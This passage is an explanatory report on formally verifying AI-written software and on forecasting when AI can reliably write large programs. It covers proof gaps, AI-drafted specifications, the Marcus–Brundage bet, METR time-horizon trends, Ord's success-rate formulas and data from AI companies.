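Two components in Philipp's collection had bugs even though the prover had accepted every proof obligation, because no obligation covered the mistakes. FrodoKEM, an encryption component, always stored two bits in each number, which is correct only for its smallest setting. Published test values for the larger settings exposed the bug. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent put two fields in the wrong order when calculating keys. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the connection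 appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed.

**Tools and hardware.** Philipp's proofs are about source code, so a bug in the compiler could still break the program. The xv6 proof avoids this problem but depends on a mathematical model of the processor, memory and devices. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one bug in the standard processor model. They then ran 77 tests to compare their complete model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 differences. Most were harmless to xv6. But the model's disk carried out requests strictly in order and the emulator's didn't, so the researchers had to change the model and part of the proof.

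The proof checker is also a program, so it can have bugs. 0dev's *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug* reports that a failed attempt to disprove the Collatz conjecture exposed an error in Lean's checker, which the developers quickly fixed. Such errors are extremely rare. The developers of Lean (2026) rely on independently written checkers as a safeguard, since a false proof would have to pass all of them.

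A program can compute the right answer and still leak a secret key if its running time depends on the key. A proof that the outputs are correct doesn't rule this out. Philipp used two measuring tools to look for such leaks, but like other tests, these tools can miss some.

The xv6 theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy the theorem. The researchers ran xv6 and saw that it works, but they have not proved that every process eventually gets to run or that one process can't spy on another's data.

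Concurrent software, however, can now be verified. The xv6 proof covers every order in which eight cores might act, although people had to work out much of the plan for the proof.

Even the correct `sort` function has such a gap. The proof treats lists as mathematical objects of any length, but Python by default stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls, so the function crashes on a list of a few thousand numbers. It would also be very slow on long lists, which the specification allows because it sets no time limit.

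### Checking specifications that AI wrote

If agents write the proof and a machine checks it, people mainly have to read the specification. In xv6, they don't need to check the 85,000 lines of specifications that the agents wrote for individual functions, because a mistake in one of those either makes the proof fail or does no harm to the main theorem. They only need to check the definitions behind the main theorem. For the theorem about typed commands, those come to 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 lines of the standard processor model.

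At 4,627 lines, that is not much shorter than the kernel, which has 6,657. But about 3,000 of the 4,627 lines describe the machine and its devices, and people verifying another program for the same machine could reuse them. The remaining 1,600 or so define what the system may do.

Vero's designers let AI draft many of their specifications, first in English and then in Lean, and a person approved each stage. They also added a check that needs no human judgment. An agent that suspects a specification is wrong can submit a proof that no program could satisfy it, or that the reference program violates it. This check revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

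The check finds specifications that demand too much, but it misses those that demand too little, like the sorting specification without "same elements", because the reference program satisfies them. A reviewer can look for these by borrowing an idea from mutation testing and writing an obviously wrong program to see whether it meets the specification.

When a program is a translation, the original can define what is correct. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* used this to avoid writing specifications by hand. For each of 1,276 items from a textbook on logic and programming, a tool generated a statement that the translation matches the original. AI models translated 97% of the items and proved these statements for them. People then spent about two days solving six very hard ones, and the models finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the verification alone would have taken people 2.5 years. As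 with the rebuilding benchmarks, any bugs in the original carry over to the new version.

Writing specifications for ordinary C code has become cheap. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that does it for an average of 62 cents and 28 minutes per program, with about 26 calls to a verification tool. By comparison, people spent five months specifying and verifying a single program that reads security certificates. But a cheap specification can still be wrong, because an AI that works it out from the code alone may write the code's bugs into it.

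### Proof for ordinary software

Kleppmann's newsletter *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* gives three reasons for that prediction. AI may soon write proofs without human input, which would make them vastly cheaper. People who review AI-written code by hand lose much of the time it saved them, but they could use proved code without reading it. And language models tend to produce plausible nonsense, which a proof checker rejects.

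Results from 2026 give the first reason more support than Kleppmann could have known about in December 2025. Philipp estimates that supervising agents takes 20 to 40 times less human work than verifying by hand. This is only a rough guide because it rests on one comparison, in which a junior developer needed six weeks for a component that took six hours of supervision. A presentation by Lean quotes Son Ho of Microsoft, who works on a verified version of the company's cryptographic library, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

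Proof still takes far more machine time than programming. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler that Claude Code wrote and verified in Lean. The agent spent nearly all of its time searching for proofs and almost none writing and testing the optimizations. Even cheap proofs may not be worth the wait for software that people will soon throw away.

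The most common reply to Kleppmann is about the specification. A reader in evakhoury's thread *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) argued that people don't know exactly what they want, so a fully verified application could still make no sense to its users. The reader added that fewer people can read a formal specification than can write the code. Antithesis, which sells software testing, argues that formal specifications are rarely complete and that a proof about a design doesn't cover the code programmers later write from it.

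The last part of that objection no longer applies to projects like xv6, where the proof is about the machine code itself. The rest still applies, and it is a serious problem for Marcus's version of the task. A user who cannot read code will not spot a missing condition in 1,600 lines of logic. An AI could explain the specification in English, but the user would then be relying on an explanation that nobody has proved correct.

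Developers can get part of the benefit without specifying everything. Almost every program should avoid crashing and reading memory it doesn't own, and Philipp's agents proved properties like these for tens of thousands of lines. Some important rules are also short, such as "Customers may see only their own orders", yet Theori's agents often left gaps in such rules as programs grew. A proof of that rule would cover every endpoint, including ones nobody thought to test. Page layout and email wording could stay unproved, since a few bugs there would matter much less.

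## Forecasts of when reliable large programs will arrive

Since 2022, people have been placing bets and publishing probabilities on whether AI will complete Marcus's programming task. Their forecasts depend partly on how fast they think AI will improve and partly on what they expect a judge to accept as "bug-free".

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Under the terms Marcus and Brundage agreed in December 2024, Brundage wins if AI can perform at least 8 of the 10 tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these 10-to-1 odds, someone who cared only about the money would need to be more than 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. Both pledged to donate their own amount whoever wins, so the result mainly determines who chooses the charities.

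A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide, which can take months. A task counts if it is technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has built a system for it. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of work per task. The computing limit is well above what recent projects cost, which was just under $20,000 for Carlini's C compiler and about $165,000 for the port of Bun. The labor limit is tighter, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed the xv6 proof for 102 days, or about 29 person-weeks if both worked full-time.

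The bet's outcome may be weak evidence about AI's programming ability, since Brundage could lose even if AI wrote perfect software. He needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks, and three of the ten are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber discoveries, so AI must do at least one of these. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. But the site's users gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of the tasks on Marcus's original list before 2030.

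### How the wording changes the odds

Metaculus also has a question on whether AI will manage Marcus's programming task before 2030. The forecast probability was 88% in September 2024, 90% in October 2024, and 95% in 2025, when the question had 237 forecasters.

| Question | Standard | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines before 2030 (Metaculus) | "Reliably" and "bug-free" | 95% | 2025 |
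| 10,000 lines by the end of 2029 (Manifold) | No more bugs than a human's version | 80% | 2025 |
| Coding described rules by 2030 (Metaculus) | "Reliable" | 63% | 2024 or earlier |
| Refactoring a 10,000-line program before 2026 (Manifold) | Readable and, if possible, more efficient | 36% | September 2024 |
| 50,000 lines by a free, public AI (Metaculus) | "Working" | July 2026 | June 2024 or earlier |

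The forecasts in the top two rows are inconsistent. A program with literally no bugs has no more bugs than a human's version, so the Manifold Markets question should be at least as likely to resolve "yes" as the Metaculus one. The Manifold question's other conditions are lenient too. Metaculus forecasters probably expected "bug-free" to be read leniently, because testing can't prove that a program has no bugs.

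Manifold's lower figure may also reflect the long wait for a payout. A trader who paid 80 in mid-2025 for a contract worth 100 at the start of 2030 would earn about 5% a year, so even traders who were nearly certain had little reason to push the price up.

The 63% forecast seems to be for a smaller job, turning described rules into code, and the question's tags include the card games Magic and Hearthstone. But the question had already closed to new predictions, so the forecast may reflect an older view of AI.

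Loose wording also makes some forecasts hard to judge. By 2025, a trader on Manifold's question *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line* thought that the coding agent Claude Code might already qualify, while another called the criteria too loose to be worth much investment. Metaculus annulled LordNPython's 50,000-line question in June 2024, when the typical forecast was July 2026. Carlini's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler some months before July 2026. It would have qualified only if "working" allows for its known faults and "free" can describe a model that cost nearly $20,000 to run.

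### How long a task AI can finish

Measured trends give forecasters a firmer basis, and the most widely used is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those rates. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, measured by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish several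 times faster.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After adding more tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

In early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That August, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking that figure literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

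Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Marcus's wording requires reliable success.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon plot in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

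### From 50% to 99%

A 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliability, since nobody would call a programmer reliable who failed half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

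2^(−*t*/*T*).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *T* as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two. Setting the formula equal to 0.99 gives *t* = *T* × log₂(1/0.99), or about *T*/70. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

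This pattern would arise if a task had many steps and a mistake at any step ruined the whole attempt. The formula fit METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. It also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate.

Other evidence counts against it. Under the formula, the 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon, but it was 25% as long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18% for GPT-5. METR also reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded on all six tries at about a third of the tasks, failed on all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance of success on each try, it would succeed on all six at only one task in 64. GPT-5's success therefore depends much more on which task it gets than on chance during each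 try.

Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the formula does not account for. A coding agent that introduces a bug in the first hour may find it in the third when a test fails. People seem to recover even better. In METR's data, people's success rate was about 50% on tasks of 1.5 hours and above 20% at 12 hours, where the formula would give 0.4%. Ord points out that part of that difference may come from combining results from people of different ability.

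In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the chance of failure per minute probably falls as a task continues. The new formula is

2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*),

where *k* = 1 gives the old one and a smaller *k* means that failures are concentrated near the start. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and had changed little as models improved.

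This correction helps on tasks longer than *T* but hurts on shorter ones, which are the ones that matter for high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the two formulas give:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant chance of failure | Longest task, falling chance (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

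METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the one with *k* and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons.

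Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to distrust the short end of these curves. The paper reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 99% horizons in the table fall in or below this 2-to-30-minute range, so a small improvement in an agent's ability could make them several times longer.

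### Long projects made of short tasks

Cotra suggests that horizons could stop being a limit once they reach a few weeks. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a project of several person-years can nearly always be split into smaller tasks. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some managing the others.

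Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than a human team would. Carlini's 16 agents already worked roughly this way.

Dividing the work among agents helps more with finishing a program than with making it correct, because a bug-free program still needs every piece to be right and the pieces to fit together. Taken at face value, Ord's revised formula even implies that splitting is harmful, because each new agent starts again at the stage where failures are most common. With *k* = 0.6, dividing a task with a 50% chance of success among ten agents would lower the chance to about 18%.

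That calculation assumes that nobody notices a failed piece. If each piece has a reliable check, an agent can redo the ones that fail, and splitting the work becomes a large advantage. Carlini's agents benefited from this until they reached the Linux kernel, which was hard to divide. For a new program with no reference version, the hard part is finding the checks.

### When the trend reaches a month of work

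To apply time horizons to Marcus's claim, we need to know how long a person would take to write 10,000 lines. Epoch AI estimated 2 to 17 weeks for gotree's 16,000 lines. In *Timelines Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 project on how quickly AI might become superhuman, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) associate changes of up to 10,000 lines with about a month of work.

Suppose the 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and that a month is 167 working hours. The date on which AI can do a month-long task then depends on the doubling time and on the required success rate:

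| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | January 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 80%, constant chance of failure | Mid-2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 99%, constant chance of failure | Mid-2028 | Late 2031 |
| 99%, falling chance (*k* = 0.6) | Mid-2029 | Early 2034 |

On the faster trend, AI reaches all of these levels before Marcus's original deadline at the end of 2029, but it reaches 99% too late for the bet with Brundage. On the slower trend, it reaches 99% after both deadlines. The choice of formula alone moves the date by one to two years, and the starting point could be too high or too low by a factor of two or more.

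Even 99% here means passing METR's automatic checks, which is easier than having no bugs. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. METR's tasks are also cleaner and better specified than most real ones.

The trend could also speed up. Cotra guessed in March that the 50% horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, which is about where the 89-day trend leads. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR later estimated that capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Help from AI itself was probably responsible for most of the increase.

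Another approach compares AI with people at each task length instead of using a fixed success rate, which suits the human-parity reading of "bug-free". *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that the people METR tested would succeed on only about 22% of 16-hour tasks, so requiring AI to succeed on 50% or 80% of them sets a higher standard than these people would meet. The length of the longest tasks on which AI was at least as reliable as these people had been doubling every 1.9 months, and AI was on course to match them at every length in late 2026 or 2027. The main weakness of this comparison is that METR's participants had little incentive to finish long tasks, so a motivated professional team would be much harder to match.

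Lifland and Jurkovic also forecast what comes after a month-long task. Their milestone of changing 10,000 lines requires only 80% reliability and gives the AI clear instructions and tests. A later milestone removes the tests and gives the AI only a vague description of what the project should deliver, which is much closer to working with Marcus's non-expert user. Lifland expected that step to take 6 months at the 2024 rate of progress, Jurkovic 3, and a group of professional forecasters 18. The wide range is understandable, because an AI without tests has to work out for itself what counts as correct.

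### The last few percent of a benchmark

Scores on whole programs have risen even faster than time horizons. On ProgramBench, the highest share of programs passing at least 95% of their tests rose from 3% in May 2026 to about 70% in autumn, while the share passing every test rose from zero to about 19%.

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the end. On such a curve, a score that rose from 3% to 70% in five months would have passed 19% about halfway through. The share of perfect programs was therefore two or three months behind the share of nearly perfect ones. If the share of perfect programs kept following the same curve, it would reach 70% in early 2027.

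There are good reasons to expect it to fall behind, since the programs still unsolved include the hardest ones and some may have unfair tests. But scores can still rise quickly near the top of a benchmark, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, though memorization may explain some of that rise.

A perfect score would still leave the bugs that no test reveals, and these may decline more slowly. An agent can fix a failing test because the failure immediately shows that something is wrong, but it would get almost no signal from bugs triggered as rarely as most of those in Adams's IBM data. Progress on these bugs depends on better ways of finding them, such as fuzzing, comparison with another program, or proof. Progress will probably be slow, but it may not be, since all three methods have improved quickly in 2026.

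### Real work at AI companies

The strongest recent challenge to these trends comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

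*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. It puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting the OpenAI figure for vague or impossible requests. Months earlier, METR had measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Estimates for newer models based on METR's results are 33 to 41 times as long as the OpenAI and Google figures.

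The essay is right about the size of the gap, and Marcus's task has some of the features that cause it, especially when a user can't explain clearly what they want. The essay also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasts predicted, but that depends on the success rate used. Fitting Ord's revised formula to the four percentages in the table gives a 50% horizon of about 35 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every four months. This estimate is rough, with so few numbers, and the mix of tasks may have changed, but it is not far from METR's trend.

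The same percentages are further evidence against a constant chance of failure. Agents completed 46% of the shorter tasks in October, so the original formula would predict about 21% for tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. The better fit has a *k* of about 0.43, close to the human value. It also implies an 80% horizon of only about ten minutes, so the essay's low figures are to be expected if agents do better on long tasks than their failure rate on short ones would suggest.

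### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts about AI and programming have been wrong in both directions.

| Forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 94% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 (Metaculus) | February 2025 | About 81%; 97% by September 2026 |
| AI writes 90% of code within 3 to 6 months (Dario Amodei) | March 2025 | About 50% at Anthropic |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 (AI 2027) | April 2025 | About 75% |
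| 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 (AI 2027's fastest curve) | April 2025 | Reached in early 2026 |
| AI can work alone for a full day by mid-2026 (Julian Schrittwieser) | 2025 | 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 |
| 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | Halfway there within weeks |

Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) drew on only ten forecasters. Their combined range was also too narrow, with even the lower quartile at about 90%.

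Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that the 90% prediction had come true within the company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true of some teams, but that AI wrote closer to 50% of the lines added across the whole company. The share of code written by AI is also weak evidence of how many bugs that code contains.

Skeptics have also dismissed forecasts too soon. In August 2025, a forum user called tdko took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against AI 2027's fastest curve. Reaching a four-hour horizon by the end of the year would have required a model about eight times better. No such model seems to have appeared in 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026.

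In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the bet's ten tasks by the end of that year, and that it wouldn't be shocking if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions* scored this as correct. Most of the near-term forecasts it checked had overestimated AI, though it notes that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to be optimists. Marcus remained skeptical in 2026. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists his April article, "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)".

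In 2025, Brundage forecast that AI would "very roughly" be superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. This is consistent with the bet, and much bolder than a claim about 10,000 lines. Taylor Lunt, another forecaster in the same collection, predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by then. OpenAI's results make Lunt's position harder to defend for research code, but the 700-firm study gives it some support, since companies wrote more code without finishing more tasks.

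Forecasters can also test the right ability under conditions that soon become outdated. *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able* was the market on a 2,000-line program. Its creator tested how much code a model could write from a single prompt. GPT-4 had managed about 50 lines, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 250 before it began making basic errors. The creator therefore thought AI was about three doublings away from success. Within about a year, agents that could run and correct their own code had written a 100,000-line compiler, although no model had learned to write one in a single attempt.
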